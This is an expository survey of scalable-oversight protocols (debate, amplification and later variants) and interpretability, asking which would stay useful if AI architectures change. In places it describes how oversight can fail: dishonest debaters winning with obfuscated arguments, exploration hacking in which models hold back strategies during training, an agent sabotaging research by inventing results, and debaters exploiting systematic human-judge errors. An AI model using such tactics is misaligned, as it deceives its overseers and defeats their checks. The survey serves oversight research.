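# Oversight Protocols and Interpretability as Hedges Against a Change of AI Architecture

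## The two research programs and what a change of architecture would change

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. A company might ask such a system to audit a million lines of code and receive a verdict that no one on staff has the time or skill to confirm. Some AI safety researchers respond by designing oversight protocols, which are fixed sets of rules that a weaker judge, usually a person or a smaller model, uses to evaluate a stronger AI system from what it says or does. Others work on interpretability, trying to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal computation.

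Most of this research now uses language models built on the transformer, a neural network design, or architecture, introduced in 2017. If dangerous AI came from a different architecture, only some of the research would still be useful. Anyone deciding which program to fund or join therefore has reason to ask which would remain more useful after such a change.

### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol for training two AI systems to win debates against each other. Both systems see a question and commit to an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the traveler's passport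 will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

The judge knew neither fact at the start and never had to compare every destination on earth. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each side looks for the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge only has to settle the final point. The debates produce a reward signal for training, so the trained system can answer questions without debating. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

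Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of a city comparing two designs for a transit system. Nobody can judge the designs well at a glance, but a person can ask one copy of an AI system what each design would cost, another which groups of riders each would serve badly, and a third what might go wrong, and then weigh the answers. The system trains to produce that combined verdict by itself. In the next round it can handle harder subquestions, which helps the person reach better verdicts for the system to train on.

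Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human H working with several copies of a system X, and X learns to predict the output of Amplify^H(X). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a shorter definition, in which a human answers a question with access to a model, and the model learns to imitate the answer. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement, such as 10%, gives X something to learn from.

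Judging a debate or combining subanswers requires only black-box access, as defined in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The evaluator can query a model and observe its outputs but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while running). Somebody still has to adjust the weights during training but does not have to understand them.

### Interpretability: methods and findings

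Developers design a neural network's training process but not the mechanisms the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding those mechanisms: researchers should be able to use their knowledge to predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

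It helps to distinguish the field's methods, which researchers can apply to many models, from the findings those methods produce about particular models.

A probe, one of the simplest methods, is a small classifier trained to detect whether some concept is present in a model's internal activity, for instance whether the text is in French. A probe detects correlations, so it can succeed even when the model does not use the information. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers record the activity that one input produces, insert it while the model processes another input, and check whether the output changes. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* describes a 2026 study that used a closely related method, by researchers from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research. The researchers altered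 a model's internal record of the sentence "The spy helped the smart poet" so that "smart" described the spy. Such edits changed the model's behavior as intended in about 90% of cases.

The sparse autoencoder addresses a different difficulty. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to re-express a model's activity as a few active features at a time, where a feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept. In symbols, it approximates an activity vector x as

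x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

Findings are more tied to a particular system than techniques are. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. This finding was unexpected, and it describes only that one network. *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes both the J-lens, an interpretability technique, and the J-space, a set of patterns that Anthropic found in the internal computations of some of its Claude models. Other researchers could try the J-lens on a different system, but they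 might not find a J-space there.

### Three cases

In the first case, developers keep using transformer language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (probably around 100 in frontier models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*). In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on information from other positions in the text. The top layer predicts the next token. Models that reason at length write their intermediate results as text, called a chain of thought, and read it back in.

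In the second case, the architecture is new, but its systems still read, write and can argue in human language. A state-space model, such as Mamba, carries a compressed state that it updates with each token, whereas a transformer looks back over the earlier tokens themselves. A hybrid model combines layers of both types. A text diffusion model starts from a noisy or incomplete passage and corrects many positions at once over several rounds, as ilSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* explains. A model with latent reasoning feeds its intermediate results back to itself as vectors, long lists of numbers that it never turns into text.

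Companies already sell or test some of these. In October 2026 the developer Inception released Mercury 3, a text diffusion model. Inception claims in *Diffusion at Scale* that the model outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models built for speed, while running four to eight times faster, though Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the benchmark results are the company's own. On latent reasoning, Hashim (2026) relays in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Automated search may add more candidates. *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026) describes an AI system that ran 1,773 experiments on substitutes for standard attention that need less computation. It produced 105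 designs that stood out in tests on models with 340 million parameters (learned numbers), and the five most promising kept their advantage across 16 tests at 1.3 billion parameters.

In the third case, the new kind of system does not learn from, reason in or report through human language. An example would be a robot controller that learns by trial and error from camera images and touch, and outputs only motor commands.

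A model that uses latent reasoning can belong to either of the last two cases. *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* (Piacente, 2026) describes BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway that works through a problem in an internal workspace and decodes only the result. Its developers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about grids of colors, and it solved 29.5% of them with two attempts each. Its answers were also grids, so it could not have defended them in words. BDH-CQ, as tested, is therefore closer to the third case, while a chatbot that reasons silently and then explains itself in English belongs to the second.

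### Four places where a system can change

"A new architecture" can refer to a change in at least four parts of an AI system and its supervision: the internal computation, the training process, the medium of the outputs, and the judge. Each can change without the others. A developer can replace attention with a running state and still train the model to predict the next word. A text diffusion model learns to repair damaged text, but its network can be a transformer. Irving and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates to save human time. The debaters need not change when this model replaces the human judge.

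| Example | Internal computation | Training process | Output medium | Judge's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space or hybrid model | New | Can stay the same | Text | Same |
| Text diffusion | Can stay a transformer | New | Text | Same |
| Latent reasoning | New | Often new | Text answers, no written reasoning | Same, with less to read |
| Robot controller trained on sensory input | Open | New | Actions | Assess actions without arguments |

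Debate and amplification depend mainly on the items in the two right-hand columns. They need outputs that a judge can follow and a judge skilled enough to follow them. They also depend on training, because rewards must push the system toward honest play. Their rules do not refer to the system's internal computation.

Interpretability depends mainly on a model's internal computation. It also depends on the training process, which determines what a network learns. A new process could make every earlier finding false even if sparse autoencoders still worked. The output medium matters less, although features are easier to name when researchers can read the text that activates them.

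### Transfer, robust bets and hedges

Transfer is the share of a research program's value that survives a given change. The amount that survives also depends on the program's value before the change, so a program worth 10 with a transfer of 50% retains more (5) than a program worth 2 with a transfer of 90% (1.8).

A robust bet is an investment that keeps its value across many possible futures. A hedge is an investment that pays off in the futures where another one fails. People often use the words as if they meant the same, and a small example with invented numbers shows why they do not:

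Program A is worth 6 in nine futures out of ten, program B is worth 10 in the same nine, and both are worth 0 in the tenth. A is a robust bet, but it does not hedge B, because both fail in the same future.

A program worth 5 in the tenth future and nothing in the others would hedge B without being robust. So a high average transfer for protocols would not show whether they hedge interpretability, which depends on how useful they are in the futures where interpretability loses its value.

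### The argument and the reply

The argument that protocols are the safer investment begins with the growing difficulty of inspecting AI systems' internals. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) starts from the premise that verifying the internal workings of powerful AI systems becomes "increasingly intractable" as their computations get faster and more complex. Protocols avoid this problem because they don't require inspecting those workings. Debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents", as Irving and colleagues put it, and in the formal game defined in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a debater can be any program that can query a black box. Amplification doesn't depend on a particular internal structure either. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained system to solve problems by its own methods, which need not resemble the way the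 person split them up.

The rules also do not strictly require language. A "statement" can be any move that the judge is able to check. Irving and colleagues treat a game of Go as a debate over who has the better position, in which even a novice can count the score at the end. In an experiment they ran, two programs argue over which digit an image shows by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that cannot see the rest. For a robot, they suggest one debate per action. The human judge also stays the same when the architecture changes, so whatever researchers learn about how people weigh arguments, and which rules help them do it better, stays true whatever kind of system is arguing. Interpretability lacks this constant because it studies the system's internals, which change with the architecture.

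Debate's rules can be applied to any system, but they may work only for some. The claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute is empirical, and the evidence for it comes from people and language models. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) review that evidence for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They report that debate improves accuracy when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but that there is so far no general gain when they do not. Their plan for making a system safe through debate starts with a pretrained model, such as a language model trained on next-token prediction, which can already argue before the first debate. A robot controller cannot argue, and if its developers attached a language model to speak for it, the judge would hear the language model's account of the controller's behavior.

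The experiments without language do not fill this gap, because they also had no human judge. A trained image classifier judged the pixel game. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on small algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in place of the person, and they say that their results provide no evidence on whether people can split up real tasks. Irving and colleagues describe natural-language debate as the eventual goal and debate without language as a stopgap until language models improved.

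Protocols may also depend on the model's internals. Debate training fails if the systems hold back strong strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to rule this out yet, and they "strongly expect" that doing so will take new white-box techniques, which examine the model's internals. If so, a new architecture that undermines interpretability could also undermine the safety argument for debate.

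Defenders of interpretability can add that their methods are, in principle, as general as the rules of debate. A sparse autoencoder needs only activity vectors, which a state-space model or a robot controller produces as readily as a transformer does. On this view, each program has a general method that has been tested mostly on language models, and researchers would have to repeat the experiments on a new kind of system to learn whether either method works there.

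## What the proofs about debate assume about the AI

The case for debate rests on mathematical proofs as well as experiments. A proof stays valid when developers change architectures, so the theorems seem to be the part of protocol research most likely to transfer to a new one. However, each theorem shows that honesty wins if the debaters have certain abilities, which a new kind of system might lack. Most of the theorems published since 2018 replace an unrealistic assumption about the debaters in an earlier theorem.

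### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved the first theorem using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. In their model the judge runs in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions alone, but with two debaters who play perfectly, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time.

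Many problems in PSPACE resemble board games. The claim that White can force a win means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on to the end. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the general pattern roughly like this:

there is a c₁ such that for every c₂ there is a c₃ … such that v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, …) is true

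Here x is the question, y is the proposed answer, v is the judge's check, and each c is a statement in the debate. One debater, the prover, defends the answer and chooses the odd-numbered statements. The other, the critic, chooses the even-numbered ones. If the answer is correct, the prover can always choose statements that let it win, whatever the critic says. If the answer is wrong, the critic can do the same against the prover. The judge runs the check once, on the statements the debaters actually made, and never has to consider what they could have said instead.

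Barnes and Christiano later added a rule called cross-examination, which penalizes a debater for inconsistent claims. Buhl and colleagues write that the rule extends the theorem to NEXP, a larger class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time even to check.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and can search through every way the debate could unfold. A debate of 100 statements, each a choice between two options, can unfold in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. The theorem applies equally to every architecture, but no real system has the computing power it assumes.

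### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters have realistic limits, a dishonest one can sometimes win. *Debate update* (2020) reports what happened when Beth Barnes and her collaborators tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers had no solution, and they thought the same problem might limit amplification.

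*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The prover claims that x is prime anyway. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false. The critic picks a range, the prover divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a number that the judge can test. Both debaters know there is a mistake, but the critic can find it reliably only by factoring x. If it guesses, it will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the prover will win.

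The judge can't solve this by siding with any critic who insists there must be a mistake, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument.

Obfuscation does not depend on architecture. Human debaters used it, and the prime number example would work against any critic that cannot factor large numbers. A new architecture would therefore have the same problem, and any protocol that solves it would still apply.

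### Human judgment as a black box

Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier could check a single prover much more powerful than itself. The theorem IP = PSPACE means that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover. The PCP theorem lets a verifier meaningfully check a specially encoded solution by reading just three randomly chosen bits of it.

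These methods don't work for human judgment because they need an exact definition of the task, such as the code of a program that checks solutions. The proof of IP = PSPACE, for example, translates the computation into algebra and tests the resulting formulas at random points. Nobody has code that checks whether a contract is fair, so a developer can only ask people and record their answers.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that receives a question as a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. A proof relativizes if it still holds when all the parties can consult an arbitrary oracle. Such a proof cannot rely on any pattern in the oracle's answers, because there might be none. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativize, because both are false with some oracles.

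Debate passes because the debaters compete. If the prover misreports what a person would say at some step, the critic can point to that step, and the judge can ask the oracle that one question. This is one reason to train two debaters instead of questioning a single system.

These proofs treat the judge as a black box, whereas auditors who speak of black-box access usually mean access to the AI. Confusing the two makes the theorems seem more general than they are. A proof that relativizes assumes nothing about how human judgment works, but it can still make strong assumptions about what the debaters can compute.

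Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, come closer to treating the AI itself as a black box. A person questions a single model without seeing its internal state, and the model may use any strategy and unlimited computing power. For example, a conference organizer could test whether a schedule has conflicts by picking one of the J requirements it must satisfy at random and checking it against fixed records. A faulty schedule fails each such check with probability at least 1/J. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. They prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does.

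That guarantee would hold under any change of architecture, but it covers fewer tasks. It requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and few open-ended questions have such checks. Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes in checking, whereas the debate proofs treat human judgment as the definition of the correct answer.

The oracle in the debate proofs is arbitrary, which helps with transfer. The theorems hold whether the questions concern legal prose or a robot's next movement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* even allows the oracle to include readings from a camera or another sensor. However, the debaters have to anticipate the oracle's answers.

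### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate requires that an honest debater on either side can win with a realistic amount of computing power, meaning in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. If the correct answer is yes, an honest prover must convince the judge with probability at least c, whatever the critic does. If it is no, an honest critic must keep that probability at or below s, whatever the prover does. The definition sets c above one half and s below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rare.

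The prover writes out its reasoning in full, the critic looks for a faulty step, and the judge checks only the step in dispute. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debaters need on the order of T log T steps and the judge needs on the order of S log T. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however large T is. If an AI system drafted a long contract, a lawyer would have to rule on only a few sentences, no matter how long the contract was. The researchers extended the result to people whose answers vary at random, and verified the main theorem for that setting in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

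This protocol avoids obfuscation because the prover must write out its entire argument. This requires a great deal of writing. A system that produced a large piece of software would also have to explain how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The theorem assumes two things about the AI that might not hold for a new architecture. The debaters must be able to produce long reasoning traces in natural language, which a careful person could in principle check from beginning to end. They must also be able to predict what people would say about each step. In the proof they can consult the oracle freely, but in practice only the judge would consult real people, and the debaters would rely on what they learned about human judgment during pretraining or earlier debates.

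A model that reasons in latent vectors could still satisfy the first demand by writing a valid justification afterward, because the theorem requires a checkable argument for the answer but does not require that the model used that argument to find it. A robot controller would not satisfy this demand. It would also lack the second ability at the start of training, because it would not have read what people write about their judgments. It would have to learn those judgments from human verdicts, which the protocol is meant to use few of.

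### Estimating where the mistake might be

Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid obfuscation without requiring the prover to write everything down. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, as before. An estimator replaces the critic and assigns a probability to each subclaim, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining question. The prover's reward is proportional to the size of the errors whose direction it predicted correctly, and the estimator loses the same amount.

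In the prime number example, the estimator can express uncertainty about where the factor is. If one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater can tell which, the estimator gives the claim about each range a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks one, most likely a range without a factor, and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. So the prover gains very little from a flaw that it can't locate either.

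The protocol requires arguments to be stable, because an estimator might otherwise make many tiny errors that go unpunished but add up to a false verdict. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the verdict has at most probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong. A small ρ therefore limits how much minor errors can affect the verdict. The protocol also multiplies rewards by ρ in each round, so an honest prover that exposes an error late in the debate recovers its earlier losses.

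If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, it loses, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept false claims. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The theorem allows the provers to be any set of functions, so it isn't specific to transformers. But it requires that some prover in the set can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, a condition called provability. If provability and stability hold on nearly all questions, then at equilibrium the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for a chosen small ε. This is an average over questions, so any particular answer could still be wrong.

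For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's gains from dishonesty. The proof constructs this estimator out of repeated queries to the prover, so the estimator's abilities depend on the prover's. The computation it needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor is already about a billion, so q has to stay small. The construction also uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good estimator of manageable size exists, but nobody could build one by following the proof, so a developer would have to hope that training finds it.

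### Sampling from a sturdy argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses immediately, or draws one subclaim at random for the next round. When the debate reaches its maximum depth, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

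Their example is an AI agent doing social science research that defends a statistical assumption on the grounds that most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says that 66 of them support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it and the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks one of those 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. It doesn't need to know in advance which papers the prover got wrong.

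Now suppose the prover says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would reverse the verdict, and the critic's chance of finding it with one draw falls to 1/50.

| What the prover says | Fewest errors if the claim is false | Critic's chance with one draw | Scale of the cost at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | About 1/4 | 4³ = 64 |
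| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 1/50 | 50³ = 125,000 |
| All 99 steps are correct, and all of them are necessary | 1 | 1/99 | 99³ = 970,299 |

The last column covers debates in which each subclaim splits into 99 more, three levels deep. Checking everything would mean answering 970,299 questions. With the two-thirds argument, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. Sixty-four independent debates would catch it about 63% of the time, and 191 would catch it 95% of the time.

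The figure of roughly 4 in this example is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues also write as ρ because it corresponds to stability. A set of answers is critical if changing all of them would reverse the verdict. Each answer gets a weight, chosen so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1 and the total of all the weights is as small as possible. That total is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4.

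The critic draws subclaims in proportion to these weights. If the prover's overall answer is wrong, its wrong answers to the subclaims form a critical set, because correcting them would reverse the verdict. These wrong answers have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in each round, so the critic draws a wrong answer in all d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

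If the developer sets the limit at ρ = 4, a prover that relies on 50 papers out of 99 loses at once and has to find a sturdier argument. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions that involve imprecise human judgments, since a conclusion that depends on every one of those judgments deserves suspicion. But the limit also excludes mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof, as in the last row of the table. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the less precise ones.

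The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, and they apply to each question instead of on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds optimally to it. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training, but their paper contains no training experiments.

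The most useful difference for a change of architecture is that the critic needs to know very little. It has to understand the structure of the argument, calculate the weights and draw at random, which an ordinary computer program could do for a simple rule such as majority vote. The 1/ρᵈ bound holds for every strategy the prover might use, so it would also hold for a prover with an unfamiliar architecture. The prover's task is harder because it must find a sturdy argument, answer all the subclaims correctly and end with questions that a person can judge.

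### A limit that applies to every architecture

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for this class of problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. To reach the correct verdict with probability at least 1 − δ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ queries to human judgment. With ρ = 4, a depth d of 3 and an error rate δ of 5%, that is 0.9 × 64, or at least 58 queries.

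The proof compares two possible versions of human judgment that agree except on a small set of questions the checker rarely asks. Those differences are enough to reverse the correct verdict, and a high ρ guarantees that such a set exists. Unless the checker asks one of those questions, it gets the same answers in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them.

The new limit is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only a fixed number of questions, because the limit also counts the critic's queries to the oracle, and the debaters in doubly-efficient debate may have to work through the entire argument.

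The theorem holds even when the checker can see the whole argument, has help from an honest critic, and can exchange unlimited messages with the prover. A more capable debater, whatever its architecture, would therefore not reduce the number of queries. The theorem does assume that the argument has the tree structure described above, with a different question for human judgment at the end of each branch.

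Researchers would have to change the assumptions to get below the limit. One option is to open the black box, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, but that would require something like reading the code of human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They also suggest using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. A protocol based on that ability might get below the limit, but it would again depend on how closely matched the two debaters were.

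### What training has to achieve

The theorems describe how debaters behave once they play well, but do not show that training will produce such debaters. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the transcript of one debate gives little reason to trust the winning answer. The hope is that a model trained to win many debates ends up giving correct answers.

Buhl and colleagues examine what would have to be true for this to make a system safe. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, concerns a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data center. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

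The argument depends on four claims. First, training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium. Second, at equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases. Third, the company keeps that fraction small by continuing to judge and retrain the agent while using it. Fourth, serious sabotage would take more bad actions than such a low error rate allows. Buhl and colleagues do not think this argument is strong with current techniques. They also restrict it to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster.

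The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. They also partly support the first by showing that efficient debaters exist at the equilibrium, but the evidence that training would find them is weak. Algorithms can find equilibria quickly in simple games whose strategies fit in a table. Debate between neural networks is not such a game, and gradient descent, the usual training method, might settle on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. If a new architecture used a different training process, it would again be uncertain whether training finds efficient debaters, and successful runs with transformers would provide little evidence either way.

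Training also fails if the debaters hold back strong strategies, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to detect it. Some analyze the model's weights or use interpretability to predict why training has leveled off, and these would need new work for a new kind of network. Others rely on behavior. For example, a developer could freeze the prover, keep training the critic, and see whether the prover's reward drops. If it doesn't, the prover was probably not holding back. This test should work for any architecture that a developer can keep training, but Buhl and colleagues expect to need white-box techniques as well.

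### Debaters that know the same things

Prover-estimator debate also assumes that the debaters have similar knowledge. Irving, who helped write the 2018 proposal and two later protocols, explains in comments on the work that the prover and the critic should have access to the same heuristics, or rules of thumb. In practice, this means that they are the same model or similar ones. "If A is a very different model, or a stronger model, this won't hold," he writes, where A is the prover. The prover could then make arguments that the critic cannot answer.

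A change of architecture does not necessarily break this condition, because a developer can have two copies of the new system debate each other. Barnes also said that debate would probably use two copies of one model.

The condition rules out pairing a new architecture with a familiar transformer as the critic. A developer who distrusts the new architecture might prefer this as a precaution, because researchers have studied transformers for years. Irving warns about this pairing. The transformer would be easier to trust, but it might miss errors that a copy of the new system would recognize.

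Irving suggests letting the critic attend to the prover's thoughts or context so that the prover cannot hide anything. Latent reasoning makes the thoughts harder to share. Any language model can read thoughts written in text. If the prover reasons in vectors, a copy with the same internal format might be able to process them, but a critic with another architecture probably could not. The developer could still give that critic the prover's context.

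The protocol by Li and colleagues relaxes the condition, since its critic can catch errors without sharing the prover's knowledge. It relies on repeated random draws, which are practical only when the prover has a sturdy argument. In theory, a developer who wants a trusted transformer to debate a model with a new architecture would therefore do better with this protocol.

### Learned facts and fallible judges

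Lechner and colleagues question this line of work's assumption that AI systems will surpass people mainly in computing power. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held conjecture, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physically possible machine. Researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve the hardest cases of problems considered intractable in complexity theory, so a superhuman AI probably could not solve them either. Lechner and colleagues think AI's advantage more likely comes from facts it has learned about the world. They cite AlphaFold as an example. Predicting the shapes of proteins looks intractable in general, but AlphaFold seems to have learned which patterns occur in nature.

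This matters because debate helps people follow a long computation by dividing it into steps, and learned knowledge may not divide as neatly. Buhl and colleagues raise the same concern about research taste, because an experienced researcher may correctly predict that a project will fail but be unable to prove it. A debate about such a judgment could end with a claim like "cases of this kind usually turn out badly," which the human judge cannot check.

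A new architecture could widen the gap. A language model learns largely from text in which people explain themselves, and much of its knowledge therefore comes with reasons people recognize. A system that learned from years of touch and camera images might know that a shelf is about to collapse but have no evidence to offer except its record of past predictions. The theorems would still be correct, but they would cover less of what that system knew.

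Lechner and colleagues also object that earlier proofs assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. They study debaters that must learn this one verdict at a time. On some problems, debaters that cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes which answers the judge considers correct, but competition, which protects the judge from deception, prevents debaters from ever learning them. The objection applies to language models, and it would apply more strongly to a system that began with no knowledge of human judgment.

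Debate can magnify the judge's errors. In standard online learning, where a learner receives labels one at a time, a small share of wrong labels eventually leads to a similarly small share of wrong predictions. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes when the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k when the judge is wrong k times. If d is large, a judge who errs occasionally can produce a system that errs often.

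Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to mostly cancel out during training, but not systematic ones. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of argument, training will teach the debaters to use it. Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) considers how a protocol might reduce the damage, and Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. A new kind of system might also find weaknesses in human judgment that language models never exploited, so research on these biases might not fully transfer even though the judges stay the same.

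## Why different architectures might learn similar internals

The debate theorems hold for any system that has the abilities they assume, but interpretability has no comparable theorems. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on almost any neural network, but what they know about earlier networks will help with a new one only if it has learned something similar. There are three main reasons to expect it would: networks may converge on the same concepts, a general system may need only a little of its knowledge at a time, and some definitions of an explanation apply to every kind of computation.

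### Three versions of the convergence hypothesis

*Zoom In*, an essay on the internals of image-recognition networks, claims that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. This claim, called universality, is the most useful of the three versions for interpretability because it covers both what a network represents and how it computes.

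The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his argument on the structure of the world rather than the structure of networks. A driver two streets from a construction site needs to know which road is closed and for how long, but not where each brick is. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims that, in general, the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system. Wentworth thinks these short summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures would learn approximately the same ones.

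*Natural Abstractions* formally proves part of the supporting theory, the Telephone theorem. When information passes through a long enough chain, each part of it either disappears or survives almost perfectly. But the theorem concerns information in the world, and does not show that a trained network stores the surviving part in a form that researchers could find.

A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. Competing scientific theories can all make good predictions about the same phenomenon, so an AI system could have concepts that work well but differ from ours. The commenter is still optimistic, because a system that learned many useful abstractions would probably learn ours among them.

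*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

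They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose thunder occurs in 10% of time periods, heavy rain in 10%, and both in 4%. Chance alone would give 1%, so the PMI is log 4. A camera and a diary that each recorded every event would give the same number. Huh and colleagues show that some networks trained to tell which observations occur together would learn vectors whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant. Two such networks, one trained on the camera's images and the other on the diary, would therefore arrange the events the same way.

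The proof requires every event to have exactly one image and one description. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for a new architecture | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | It contains familiar features and circuits | Networks with the same skills use different circuits |
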